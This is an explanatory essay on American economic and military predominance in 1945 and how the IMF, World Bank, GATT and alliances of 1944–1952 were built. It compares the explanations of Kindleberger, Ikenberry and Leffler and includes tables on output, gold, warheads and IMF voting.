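# American predominance in 1945 and the building of the postwar order

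## The settlement of 1944 to 1952 and the explanations offered for it

The postwar order is the set of institutions, alliances and rules that governments set up between 1944 and 1952 under American leadership, mainly among non-communist states. It includes the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the United Nations, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the North Atlantic Treaty and the American security treaty with Japan. The United States came out of the war far richer than any other state, and it alone had the atomic bomb until 1949. Most non-communist governments joined the arrangements it proposed, though many bargained hard first. Scholars still disagree about why they joined, and their explanations differ on what a state can achieve with a large lead in power.

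### From Bretton Woods to the peace with Japan

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1944 | Delegates of 44 governments meet at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agree to found the IMF and the World Bank |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders; four Allied powers occupy it |
| June 1945 | Fifty states sign the United Nations Charter in San Francisco |
| September 1945 | Japan signs its surrender; an occupation under American command begins |
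| December 1945 | Washington agrees to lend Britain $3.75 billion |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which Moscow opposes |
| June 1947 | Secretary of State George Marshall proposes aid for European reconstruction |
| October 1947 | Twenty-three governments sign the GATT, a set of tariff cuts and trade rules |
| March 1948 | Governments meeting in Havana sign a charter for an International Trade Organization, which Congress never approves |
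| April 1949 | Twelve governments sign the North Atlantic Treaty |
| May 1949 | West German politicians found the Federal Republic in the three western zones |
| September 1951 | Japan signs a peace treaty with 48 states and a security treaty with the United States |
| April 1952 | Both treaties take effect and the occupation of Japan ends |

American officials wanted to prevent a return to the economic conditions of the 1930s. In the College Board's *Cold War and Global Hegemony, 1945-1991*, the historian Melvyn Leffler stresses that they designed the IMF and the World Bank in 1943 and 1944, long before they envisaged a cold war, because they blamed the trade quotas and currency controls of the interwar years for the Depression and for fascism. British ministers needed dollars and wanted time to recover before opening their currency and imperial trading area to American competition. Stalin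 wanted obedient governments in eastern Europe and a say in the revival of Germany and Japan, which he thought inevitable. To secure that say, he told communists in France and Italy to avoid provoking his wartime allies. French governments feared a German revival about as much as he did, and asked for military aid and guarantees. German and Japanese leaders had little say at first, and later wanted their sovereignty back.

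### Offers, threats and terms without a choice

Inducement means winning consent by making agreement worth more to the other side than refusal. The French government took Marshall aid because it could not otherwise pay for enough American food and fuel. Coercion means winning compliance by threatening to make the other side worse off than it is now. In 1949 American officials warned the Dutch that Congress might cut off their Marshall aid unless they came to terms with Indonesian nationalists. An imposed settlement is one the other side cannot refuse. In February 1946 the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, wrote a new constitution in about a week and handed it to the Japanese government, which could adjust the draft but not reject it.

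The French and Dutch examples involve the same money, but one concerns a new offer and the other the loss of something already in hand. A signature therefore proves less than one might think. The political scientist Robert Jervis once remarked that a man who hands his wallet to a robber has not joined an institution, even if the robbery recurs and both of them know what to expect. His colleague Randall Schweller revived the example in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters.

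A state's outside option is what it would get if it refused the deal on offer. This limits the conditions it will accept, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a war-damaged country stands at 40 on some scale of welfare and will stay there if it refuses an American loan. The loan would raise it to 70, but the conditions attached would lower that by *c*. The country accepts if 70 − *c* is more than 40, so *c* must be below 30. Suppose also that the lender loses 20 points by making the loan and gains one point for each point the conditions take from the borrower. The lender then needs *c* to be above 20, so both sides gain if *c* is between 20 and 30.

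If the country can find dollars elsewhere, so that refusal is worth 55, it will accept conditions of at most 15. The lender still needs 20, so the deal fails. A threat lowers the value of refusal instead. If the lender can cut off the country's existing trade and so reduce that value to 25, the country will accept conditions of up to 45. With conditions of 40, it signs and ends up at 30, ten points below where it stood before the lender approached it.

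Each of the three main explanations of the postwar order changes a different number in this bargain.

### Kindleberger: one state pays for what all use

Charles Kindleberger was an American economist who handled German and Austrian economic affairs at the State Department from 1945 to 1947 and then advised on the Marshall Plan. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain was no longer able to stabilize the international economy and the United States was unwilling to. He thought a stabilizing country had to keep a market open for goods that others could not sell, continue lending abroad when private lenders pulled back, and supply emergency credit in a panic.

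Economists would call the resulting stability a public good, meaning that no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Such goods tend to be undersupplied because every country would rather let another pay. But a country will provide one alone if it is so large that its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. In the example above, suppose the lender gains 25 from a steadier world economy. The loan costs it only 20, so it will lend even if the conditions are worth nothing to it. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in Cohen 2008, *A Really Big Question*). Political scientists developed this idea into hegemonic stability theory, in which a hegemon is a state strong enough to organise relations among the others. Eichengreen and DeLong, in their *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in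 Depression 1929-1939*, still count the need for a hegemon among the book's chief lessons.

If this account is right, Washington should have carried most of the cost of the new institutions, tolerated allies who paid less than their share, and kept its market open even when others closed theirs. The order should also have weakened as the American share of world output fell, a prediction Robert Keohane later disputed. The evidence for the theory was thin from the start, because it generalises from two cases, late Victorian Britain and the United States after 1945. Critics such as Duncan Snidal also pointed out that a small group of middling states might share the cost just as well.

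A further difficulty, probably the more serious one for the cases of the 1940s, is that much of what the United States supplied was not a public good. It could refuse a loan or withhold a guarantee, which allowed it to bargain over the terms. A state that bargains in this way looks less like Kindleberger's benefactor and more like any other party in a strong negotiating position.

### Ikenberry: the strong state ties its own hands

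In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that wins a great war gains a sudden advantage in power. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they will support. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. If they expect the victor to decline, they also have a reason to wait for better terms.

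Ikenberry explains the settlement as an exchange in which the strong state accepts rules and procedures that limit how it can use its power later, and the weaker states commit themselves now to arrangements that suit the strong state. He borrows the logic from constitutions, under which a party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner cannot use one victory to take everything. Institutions between states can "limit the returns to power" in the same way.

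In the numerical bargain, suppose the borrower expects to lose another 15 later because it depends on the lender. Accepting is now worth only 55 before conditions, so the borrower will bear conditions of at most 15, and the lender needs 20. The deal fails, although both sides would have gained from it. If the lender can bind itself so that the expected later loss falls to 5, the borrower will bear 25 and a deal is possible. The strong state gains by binding itself in this way, because it gets a deal it could not otherwise have had.

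Ikenberry argues that such an exchange is easier when the gap in power is wide and the states involved are democracies. A wide gap gives the leader more to trade and the others more to fear. Democracy helps because outsiders can watch a democratic government make its decisions, lobby it, and put more faith in its promises. In 1815 Britain was dealing with autocracies whose commitments depended on the will of rulers like Tsar Alexander. He thinks an institutional bargain was within reach in 1919, and he blames its loss largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed chances. In 1945 the gap was wider than on either occasion, and the important states in western Europe were democracies.

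If he is right, the cases should show Washington giving up freedom of action it could have kept, and weaker governments asking for more American commitment and worrying that they would get too little. Arrangements among democracies should bind more tightly than any agreement with Moscow, and they should last after American power has shrunk.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but disputed its central idea. He argues that an institution is either an instrument of strong states, which can bind only weak ones, or independent of strong states and unable to bind them. Either way, it cannot restrain the strongest state once that state's leaders decide that their interests lie elsewhere. Schweller argues that the allies did not combine against the United States after the Soviet Union fell because they shared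 its goals and had no reason to fear it. He thinks Ikenberry reverses cause and effect, since peace among the industrial democracies kept the institutions alive.

Ikenberry's book, published before the review, already contains much of his reply. He grants that Washington tried to lock other states in while keeping itself as unencumbered as possible. But he maintains that the institutions somewhat limited American power, and that theories based on power alone cannot explain why victors relied on institutions more in 1919 than in 1815, and still more in 1945. He argues that these theories also cannot explain the calm of the 1990s, when many of their proponents expected NATO to decay and Germany and Japan to return to strategic rivalry. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), he revisited the argument in light of the Iraq war, the rise of China and the Trump administration's "radical assault"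 on the order.

In the 2002 letters, Jervis defends institutions by arguing that they have most of their effect before the moment of decision. He argues that NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, and that Germany has no nuclear weapons today in large part for that reason. The GATT increased trade, which created groups at home with a stake in more of it. Yet Jervis allows that the United States was powerful and insular enough to resist much of this influence, and that Schweller is more convincing on the restraint of Washington itself. Henry Nau objects instead that Ikenberry's own causes are the gap in power and the presence of democracies, which makes the institutions look more like a result than a cause.

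In the 1940s, though, the slow effects that Jervis describes had not had time to work. Habit cannot explain why a government signs a new treaty; only a promise it expects the other side to keep can. For the founding years, then, Schweller's question is fair to ask of each case: did an institution ever lead Washington to do something it would not otherwise have done? Schweller proposes a separate test for the later years. If institutions shape what states want, members should stray from the rules less and less often, even while the leading state declines. If they stray more often, the institutions only reflected that state's power.

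### Leffler: preponderance out of fear

Glaser (2019) complains more broadly that writing on the liberal order focuses on relations among its members and neglects their relations with outside states. Leffler's explanation begins with those outside states. He argues that American officials did not expect Stalin to attack. His chapter *The American Conception of National Security* (2019) traces their fear to the war, which had taught them that an adversary could take over other countries and use their resources to build its own military power. Moscow might now gain control of such resources without fighting, because hunger and unemployment were drawing people to communism. According to Leffler's College Board essay, the Italian Communist Party grew from 5,000 members in 1943 to 1.7 million at the end of 1945. In September 1947 the CIA judged that the greatest danger to American security was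 "the possibility of economic collapse in Western Europe", followed by communists coming to power.

Washington therefore sought what Leffler calls a preponderance of power, which meant keeping western Europe, western Germany and Japan, and their industry, out of the Soviet sphere of influence. It relied mainly on money to do this, and Kirkus Reviews' summary of his book of that name puts the American-financed revival of the European and Asian economies at the heart of the policy.

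This fear lowers the terms a lender will accept. Suppose the lender expects a refused borrower to drift into the rival camp, and counts that as a loss of 15. It will now lend in return for conditions worth as little as 5, where before it needed 20, so the borrower's weakness gives it leverage. Leffler finds that the French used such leverage when they objected to American plans for reviving Germany and held out for strategic commitments. The North Atlantic Treaty was part of the result. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad calls such arrangements "empire by invitation".

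Leffler's explanation is easier to check than the other two because it implies when American policy should have changed. If it is right, American terms should have been hard while officials felt safe and softened as they became afraid, especially from 1947. Washington should have tolerated allies' discrimination against American goods when the alternative was their collapse, and been slow to bargain away a military advantage such as the bomb. In Germany and Japan, it should have put recovery ahead of reform once it began to worry about losing them. Leffler dates that change in Japan to 1948.

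Leffler's security explanation fits Bretton Woods less well. The Soviet Union was an ally in July 1944 and sent a delegation to the conference, and by Leffler's own account the planners there were thinking about the Depression. Curt Cardwell argues that American leaders waged the Cold War itself more to preserve a liberal world economy than to contain Moscow. He says the dollar gap drove policy as late as 1950, because war-damaged countries didn't have enough dollars to pay for American goods. The economic and security motives are easier to separate in the agreements Washington made before it had settled on an enemy than in its policy after 1947, when the same shipment of coal or wheat served both.

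## How large the American advantage was in 1945

Kindleberger, Ikenberry and Leffler all start from an American lead, but its size depends on the measure used. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compared the wartime economies using Angus Maddison's estimates, which value every country's production at a common set of prices. On these figures, American output grew by 84 per cent between 1938 and 1945 and British output by 17 per cent, while Soviet output fell by about 4 per cent.

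| | United States | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 1938 (billions of 1990 dollars) | 800 | 284 | 359 |
| Output in 1945 (billions of 1990 dollars) | 1,474 | 331 | 343 |
| Official gold, end of 1945 (billions of dollars) | 20.1 | 2.0 | about 2.3 |
| Major warships built, 1942–44 | 6,755 | 651 | 55 |
| Combat aircraft built, 1942–44 | 153,100 | 61,600 | 84,800 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns built, 1942–44 | 86,000 | 20,700 | 77,500 |
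| Armed forces in 1945 (millions) | 11.4 | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| War dead (millions, approximate) | 0.4 | 0.45 | 27 |

Harrison supplies the figures for output, weapons and troops. He has corrected a spreadsheet error that overstated Soviet output in the printed version, so works that rely on the printed table understate the American lead over the Soviet Union. The Soviet economy shrank by a third between 1940 and 1942, when Germany overran territory that had been home to about 85 million people. Demographers usually put the Soviet dead at 27 million, roughly sixty times the American or British toll.

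The lead was widest at sea, where American yards built ten times as many major warships as British yards. That count does not adjust for ship size or losses. Deschamps writes in *The United States* that the country also had two thirds of the world's merchant shipping, but gives no source. The lead was much smaller on land. Soviet factories built nearly as many tanks as American factories, and five times as many mortars.

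At the end of 1945 the world's monetary authorities held about $36 billion in gold. The Federal Reserve Bulletin's *The Postwar Drain on Foreign Gold and Dollar Reserves* (1948) puts the American share at 55 per cent, though it describes its Soviet figure as conjectural. Popular accounts such as the National WWII Museum's *Great Responsibilities and New Global Power* usually say two thirds. That would have been right in 1940, when the share peaked at 67.5 per cent, according to veridelisi's calculation from Federal Reserve reports in *the historical gold reserve data*. The *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online* shows the American stock falling from $22.8 billion in 1941 to $20.1 billion in 1945. Over the same years many other countries earned more than they could spend on the goods available. By the end of 1947 the American share was back above 60 per cent.

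Trade figures differ similarly. The museum gives the United States more than a third of world exports, while Deschamps gives it a quarter of world trade. Both may be right, because the United States exported much more than it imported. In 1946 and 1947 it imported only 40 cents' worth of goods for every dollar's worth it exported. If it had 33 per cent of world exports, it had about 13 per cent of world imports, which averages to 23 per cent of world trade, close to Deschamps's figure.

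### Soldiers and bombs

The American army shrank quickly after the war. Deschamps says it fell from eleven million men in 1945 to one and a half million the following year, though it probably reached that level only in 1947. The Soviet Union demobilised too. Nikita Khrushchev said in 1960 that Soviet forces had shrunk to about 2.9 million by 1948, when Western intelligence believed they were much larger. By either estimate, the Soviet Union had more soldiers than the United States and already had troops in the middle of Europe.

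What Washington had instead was the atomic bomb and the B-29, a long-range bomber of which American factories built nearly 4,000. Soviet engineers copied B-29s that had landed on their territory, and the copy first flew in 1947. The number of bombs, however, was very small. The US Department of Energy, or DOE, and an American environmental group, in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, give different counts:

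| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| NRDC | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

Most of the difference between the DOE and NRDC figures probably comes from the date of the count. Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* reports at least nine bombs by 30 June 1946 and thirteen by the end of June 1947. These figures match the DOE entries, which suggests that DOE counted at mid-year. NRDC counted at the end of the year, and production was rising fast.

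The air force could not have dropped even thirteen bombs at short notice. In early 1947 the parts in store were probably enough for about seven, and none was assembled. Norris and his colleagues explain that the Mark III, the first model in regular production, was too large and heavy, took a long time to assemble, and had overly complicated fuses and a weak tail. Only specially modified B-29s could carry it. Few people knew this, because Washington kept the numbers secret. According to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the government first released official figures for these years in 1993. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* lists no bombs for Britain or the Soviet Union until 1949, when the Soviets had one. Britain's first appears in 1953.

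### Half the world's output, or about 30 per cent

The best-known claim about American strength in 1945 is that the country produced half of the world's output. The claim's origin is uncertain. George Kennan, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, made a similar claim in the staff's *Review of Current Trends* in February 1948, writing that the United States had "about 50% of the world's wealth but only 6.3% of its population". He gave no source, and he was describing wealth, a stock of assets, rather than a year's production. He was arguing that such a gap would make Americans unpopular in Asia and that they should attempt less there.

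Later writers repeated the figure of one half but applied it to different measures. Deschamps writes that the United States had more than half the world's "productive capacity", and the National WWII Museum says it had more than half the world's manufactures. A 2023 commentary in The Japan Times gives it "more than half the world's economic output". Other estimates are far lower. A Project Syndicate column puts the American share at nearly 30 per cent at the end of the war, and The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet* puts it at 27.3 per cent in 1950, which matches Maddison's figure.

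Harrison's tables contain enough data to test these claims. His wartime series covers eight countries, whose combined output in 1945 was $2,808 billion. For most of the rest of the world he gives output only for 1938, totalling about $1,754 billion. The table below combines the two totals and then changes one choice at a time.

| Basis | Calculation | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight large economies, 1945 | 1,474 ÷ 2,808 | 52% |
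| World, 1945 | 1,474 ÷ 4,562 | 32% |
| World, 1938 | 800 ÷ 4,069 | 20% |
| World, 1946 | 1,179 ÷ 4,267 | 28% |
| World, 1945, at rough market exchange rates | 1,474 ÷ 3,213 | 46% |
| World manufacturing, 1945, with invented proportions | 442 ÷ 874 | 51% |

In 1945 the United States produced half the output of the great powers and about a third of the output of the world. The world figure assumes that the smaller countries and the colonies produced as much in 1945 as in 1938. Many produced less, but even if their combined output had been a fifth lower, the American share would be only 35 per cent.

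The choice of year also matters, because 1945 was a year of war production. Chiffrephilia's *1946 & all that* (2010) shows that in Maddison's data American output fell by more than a fifth in 1946, the sharpest drop on record, while output in the rest of the world changed little. The 28 per cent in the table assumes a fall of exactly a fifth. The size of the wartime rise is also somewhat uncertain. CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War* puts American growth between 1940 and 1945 at 72 per cent, while Harrison puts it at 56 per cent. Wartime output is hard to value because only governments buy bombers and officials fixed the prices of much else. The higher growth figure gives an American share of 34 per cent in 1945.

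The American share also depends on which prices are used. A haircut in Delhi costs far less in dollars than one in Chicago. Maddison counts the two as equal, but a calculation at market exchange rates counts the one in Delhi as a small fraction of the other. *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (Lawrence 2018) gives the United States 40 per cent of world output in 1960, apparently at market rates. Suppose its share at Maddison's prices was still 27.3 per cent that year. Everyone else's output at market rates must then have been about 56 per cent of its value at Maddison's prices. Applying the same discount to 1945 produces the 46 per cent in the table. This estimate is rough, because most currencies in 1945 were not freely exchangeable and their official rates meant little.

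Suppose manufacturing made up 30 per cent of American output but only 14 per cent of output elsewhere, where far more people farmed and many factories were in ruins. The United States would have had 51 per cent of the world's manufacturing with 32 per cent of its total output, so the museum's claim is believable. The claim in The Japan Times is much harder to defend, and a third of world output is a better estimate for 1945.

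### What the totals leave out

Maddison's prices are useful for comparing living standards or the capacity to fight a long war, but less useful for judging what one government could get from another. A haircut in India adds to India's total, but India could not use it to buy American wheat. The estimates also leave out gold, debts and war damage. For the poorer colonies they are partly guesswork, and Harrison calls his output figures indicative rather than precise.

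The best-known composite index of national power comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist David Singer founded in the 1960s. It averages a country's share of the world total on six measures: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The American score for 1945 is roughly 38 per cent.

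This index counts soldiers' pay and steel but not gold, credit or food exports, and it counts the atomic bomb only as spending. Demobilisation also distorts it. In 1945 the United States had 49 per cent of the combined American and Soviet forces. After demobilisation its share was 34 per cent, based on 1.5 million American troops and Khrushchev's figure of 2.9 million Soviet troops. That fall lowers the American score, but it made no difference to a French government that needed coal.

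### Share, ratio or need

The American share of the world total is relevant to Kindleberger's argument because it suggests how willing Washington might have been to pay alone for a stable world economy. It is much less useful for judging what a particular government would accept in return, because that depends on the government's alternatives.

The ratio of output between two countries is probably the right measure for a war or an arms race, but it does not explain why Britain was more open to American terms than the Soviet Union was. In 1945 American output was 4.5 times British output and 4.3 times Soviet output, and Britain and the Soviet Union had similar amounts of gold. Yet Britain joined the new financial institutions and took an American loan with conditions, while the Soviet Union never ratified the Bretton Woods agreements.

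Ideology explains part of the Soviet refusal of American money, and so does Stalin's wish to keep his economy closed to outsiders. But although its people were much poorer than the British and had suffered far more, the Soviet government could survive without the money because the country traded little and mined its own gold. The Federal Reserve Bulletin names it as the only country to make a substantial gain in gold during 1947, when almost every other country was losing gold. Britain imported much of its food and had to pay for it in currencies that foreigners would take, and this shaped its bargaining over the American loan.

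So the most important measure in a negotiation was how much the partner needed something that only Washington could supply. This need was harder to measure than output. It varied between countries and could change within months, and a government could reduce it by making its own people go without. Washington's leverage also depended on its willingness to withhold the goods, which Leffler's account gives reason to doubt after 1947.

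### The dollar gap

The shortage of dollars abroad, or dollar gap, is the clearest case of such a need. In 1946 and 1947, according to the Federal Reserve Bulletin, foreign countries bought American goods and services worth $34.9 billion and sold the United States $15.5 billion worth. That left them $19.4 billion short. American government loans and grants brought in $11.1 billion. Private American investment and gifts added $2 billion, and the IMF and the World Bank another $0.8 billion. Foreign countries raised $6.7 billion more by selling gold and other assets and running down their dollar balances. (The sources of money add up to slightly more than the deficit because the statistics are imperfect.)

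Europe could not close the gap by selling more to Americans, because it had little to sell. It had supplied 40 to 50 per cent of American goods imports between the wars, but supplied 15 per cent in 1947. Its factories needed imported fuel and materials to produce much for export, and many of those now came from the United States. Trade within Europe did not help much either, because few currencies were convertible, meaning that they could be freely exchanged for other currencies, above all dollars. A Belgian firm that earned French francs could not simply use them to buy machinery in Ohio.

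Foreign countries' reserves could not last either. At the end of 1945 these countries held nearly $23 billion in gold and dollar balances, and paying the whole deficit from them would have used up most of that in two years. The countries in the worst difficulty also had the least to draw on. By the end of 1947 Britain, Switzerland and the Soviet Union held 46 per cent of the official gold outside the United States and the IMF. France had lost $1.3 billion in gold and dollars in two years and had about $765 million left, enough for fourteen months at the same average rate. The new IMF was of little immediate help. During 1947 foreign governments paid $670 million in gold into it and drew out $462 million in dollars.

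The sums were modest for the United States. Government aid in 1947 came to $5.8 billion, a little over 2 per cent of a national output of roughly $250 billion. Deschamps adds that Americans needed foreign customers to avoid a surplus of goods at home, which gave Washington a reason to lend. Still, an American exporter could look for buyers at home, whereas a French importer had few other places to find wheat or coal in that quantity. The United States had leverage because it could provide the aid more easily than the recipients could do without it.

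The United States probably had more bargaining power in 1947 than at any time during the war, even though its share of world production had fallen since 1945 and its army had shrunk by more than four fifths. Over those two years its exports grew, its share of the world's gold rose, and its partners came close to running out of money. By contrast, when delegates met at Bretton Woods in July 1944, the American wartime supply programme known as Lend-Lease was still meeting a large part of the allies' needs, and foreign countries' reserves were higher than before the war.

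## Bretton Woods, 1944: money and voting power

The delegates who met at Bretton Woods in July 1944 were planning for a dollar shortage that had hardly begun. They disagreed about who should lend to a country that could not pay for its imports, and whether a country that sold far more than it bought should have to change its policies too. British and American officials had argued over these questions for two years, working from a draft by John Maynard Keynes, the economist who advised the British Treasury, and another by Harry Dexter White, who handled international finance for US Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau.

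### An overdraft or a common pool

Keynes (1942), in *Proposals for an International Clearing Union*, wanted central banks to settle their debts as customers of a single bank do, through accounts held in a new unit called bancor. When a country bought more abroad than it sold, the union would debit its account and credit the countries in surplus. Members would not have to pay anything in beforehand, and the union could never run out of bancor, because bancor could only move from one account to another. Each country's quota, based on its pre-war trade, would cap its overdraft. Riddle (1943), in *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, put the quotas at about $30 billion in total if every country except the wartime enemies joined.

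White proposed a fund of at least $5 billion. Members would pay in gold and their own currencies, and a country short of dollars could buy them from the fund with its own currency. If the American quota were $2 billion, Washington would owe no more than that, whereas under Keynes's plan it might in theory have had to accept nearly $26 billion in bancor for American goods. The Spectator (1944) reported that Americans disliked lending to countries "on their note of hand alone". According to the Bank of England's *The International Monetary Fund*, Keynes wanted countries to draw automatically within generous limits, while White wanted tighter limits and control over each drawing.

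Keynes also wanted creditors to share the work of adjustment. A country would pay 1 per cent a year on any balance, debit or credit, above a quarter of its quota, and another 1 per cent on any balance above half. A country with a large credit would have to discuss remedies, such as lower tariffs or more spending at home, with the union's board. But it would keep "the ultimate decision in its own hands", so the pressure on creditors was milder than the plan's reputation suggests. Even so, Riddle found it hard to imagine the United States agreeing to pay interest on money that others owed it. White's plan had no such charge. If the fund ran short of a currency, it would report on the causes, ration what it had and try to borrow more.

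### A deficit of $300 million a year

Suppose a country's trade gives it 4 per cent of the quotas under either plan. It runs a deficit of $300 million a year with the United States and has no reserves to spare. Suppose also that it pays a quarter of its quota to White's fund in gold, and that the fund will sell it dollars up to the value of that gold plus its whole quota. The third column applies the rules that the conference adopted.

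| | Keynes's union | White's fund | IMF as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quotas | $30 billion | $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| This country's quota | $1,200 million | $200 million | $352 million |
| Most it can draw in the first year | $300 million | $250 million | $88 million |
| Most it can draw in all | $1,200 million | $250 million | $440 million |

In Keynes's union, the country could cover its whole deficit for two years before the board could attach conditions. To borrow more, it might have to devalue, control outflows of capital or hand over gold. If it complied, it could keep borrowing for about two more years, though the board could press it to change its policies once its debt passed three quarters of the quota. In White's fund, the country would use up the value of its own gold in two months. After that, the fund could set conditions if it thought the country was drawing too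 fast, and the dollars would run out within ten months.

The difference would have been large. With overdrafts growing by a quarter of quota each year, foreign countries could have drawn up to $13 billion from Keynes's union in 1946 and 1947. That is two thirds of their actual dollar deficit, and more than the American government lent or gave them. This upper limit assumes that every country needed its full allowance. The charge on an American credit of $13 billion would have been about $230 million a year.

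American farms and factories would have supplied the goods in either case. But under Keynes's plan foreign governments could have bought them without asking Congress, and a French or British minister who disliked the terms of an American loan would have had another source of dollars. This would have weakened America's bargaining position with every borrower, which was probably a stronger reason for Washington to reject the plan than the interest charge.

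### Quotas, votes and gold

The governments dropped both bancor and unitas, the unit of account White had proposed. The Spectator (1947) judged that the resulting fund resembled the American plan more than the British one. Under the United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference's *Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944), usually known as the Articles, a member paid in its quota partly in gold and the rest in its own currency. The gold portion was the smaller of a quarter of the quota and a tenth of the member's official gold and dollars. The member could then normally draw a quarter of its quota in a year. On that basis France could draw about $112 million a year, while it was losing an average of $650 million a year in gold and dollars.

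Each member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota.

| | Quota (millions of dollars) | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 27,750 | 28.0% |
| Britain | 1,300 | 13,250 | 13.4% |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 12,250 | 12.4% |
| China | 550 | 5,750 | 5.8% |
| France | 450 | 4,750 | 4.8% |
| India | 400 | 4,250 | 4.3% |
| Nineteen Latin American republics | 489.5 | 9,645 | 9.7% |
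| All 44 countries | 8,800 | 99,000 | 100% |

Most decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could lose them. Changing quotas needed four fifths of all votes. Amending the Articles needed the same majority and the consent of three fifths of the members. With 28 per cent of the votes, the United States could block either change on its own. Britain needed the support of other members to do so. Together with the dominions and India, it had about 25 per cent.

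The veto was part of White's design from the beginning. In April 1943 a New Zealand newspaper report, archived in Papers Past, pointed out that an 80 per cent rule and a 25 per cent American vote would let Washington block any important operation. The compromise plan that the Canadian government published that July left out the "virtual veto", according to *Post-War Currency*, also in Papers Past. White's revised draft of August 1943 would have limited each country to a fifth of the votes, but the Articles have no such cap.

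The basis for quotas mattered as much as the majority rule. Keynes's trade formula would have given the United States 14 per cent of the votes, Britain 16 per cent and the British Empire as a whole 35 per cent. White's formula also counted gold and national income, both of which favoured the United States. According to Papers Past's *U.S, Plan For International Stabilisation Fund*, the August draft still did not make trade the main basis for votes.

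The United States has kept this veto even though its share of the votes has fallen. The IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* records seven amendments, the latest in force since 2016. The most important decisions now need 85 per cent of the votes, so the American share, about 16.5 per cent in recent years, is still just enough to block them.

The Articles gave the dollar a special place too. Every member declared a par value for its currency, either in gold or in dollars at their gold content of 1 July 1944, when an ounce of gold cost $35. It then had to keep exchange rates within 1 per cent of parity. A government that freely bought and sold gold at the fixed price met this duty. In practice the United States did that, and most others held their rates by buying and selling dollars, until the United States ended the gold link in 1971. Changing the gold price for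 all members at once required a majority of all votes and the consent of each member with at least a tenth of total quotas, which meant the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

The second institution, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, or World Bank, was to make long-term loans. OMB.report's *Bretton Woods Agreement Act* gives its authorised capital as $10 billion, which members could raise only by a three-fourths majority. The United States had 31.4 per cent of the votes, enough to block an increase as well. The New Zealand Government's *United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference* (1944), a report by its delegation, explains that members paid in only a fifth of their subscriptions. The rest served as a guarantee for the Bank's creditors.

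Each member was to pay a tenth of that fifth in gold and the rest in its own currency. The United States would therefore pay in $635 million in gold and dollars, and the other members together only about $120 million in gold. To lend more dollars, the Bank had to borrow them, and it needed a government's approval to borrow in that government's country. New York was the only large market with money to lend, so this rule gave the US government a second way to control the Bank.

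According to the New Zealand report, governments tended to ask for larger quotas in the Fund, where a quota set how much they could draw, but wanted smaller subscriptions to the Bank, where a subscription set how much they might have to pay.

### What Washington conceded

The American subscription rose from about $2 billion in White's plan to $2.75 billion, and the whole fund from $5 billion to $8.8 billion. Washington also gave way on exchange rates. White's draft would have required three quarters of the votes for most changes after the first three years. Under the Articles, a member could change its initial rate by up to a tenth without the Fund's consent. For a larger change, it had to show a "fundamental disequilibrium", but the Fund could not base an objection on the member's domestic social or political policies. British ministers wanted that protection so that foreign creditors could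 not force unemployment on Britain.

The most valuable concession was the transition period. A member could keep its wartime restrictions on payments until it was satisfied that it could manage without them. The Fund would begin reporting on the restrictions after three years, and after five years a member had to consult the Fund about keeping them, but there was no final date for removing them. Most western European governments kept such restrictions until the end of 1958. Britain lost much of this protection through the terms of its American loan, and The Japan Times describes the heavy selling of sterling after the pound became convertible in July 1947.

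The scarce-currency clause looked more radical. If demand for a currency seriously threatened the Fund's ability to supply it, the Fund had to declare it scarce and ration it. Other members could then limit their residents' payments in that currency while the shortage lasted. Everyone knew that the currency would be the dollar, so the United States was agreeing in advance to let others discriminate against its exports. On paper this is a clear case of self-binding, because a simple majority could make the declaration and Washington had no veto.

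The Fund never used the clause, as Dellas and Tavlas note in their work on the dollar shortage. A general scarcity of dollars entitled the Fund only to issue a report, although they describe the clause as a remedy for such a scarcity. Other members could restrict payments only when the Fund's own supply was in danger, and the limits on drawing made that unlikely. The American subscription alone included about $2 billion in dollars, more than four times what governments drew during 1947, so the Fund could have plenty of dollars even when they were desperately short in Paris. A declaration was also less necessary during the transition period, because most governments were already restricting dollar payments legally. The Fund's failure to use the clause is therefore little evidence of whether Washington would have kept its promise.

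### Approval in Washington and London

Signing at Bretton Woods did not commit a government to join. The Articles could take effect only after governments with 65 per cent of the quotas accepted them, and governments had until the end of 1945 to join as original members.

Morgenthau had presented the agreed outline of the Fund to what Time called a sympathetic Congress in April 1944. The Treasury then campaigned for the agreements as a way to win export markets and jobs, and to prevent the kind of economic warfare that had preceded the war. Many bankers accepted the World Bank but opposed the Fund because they thought it would lend to countries that could not repay. Some preferred to stabilise the dollar and the pound first. Riddle had made a similar complaint about both drafts, which gave every member a line of credit before anyone had examined its finances. Senator Robert Taft, a leading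 Republican, thought the money would be wasted.

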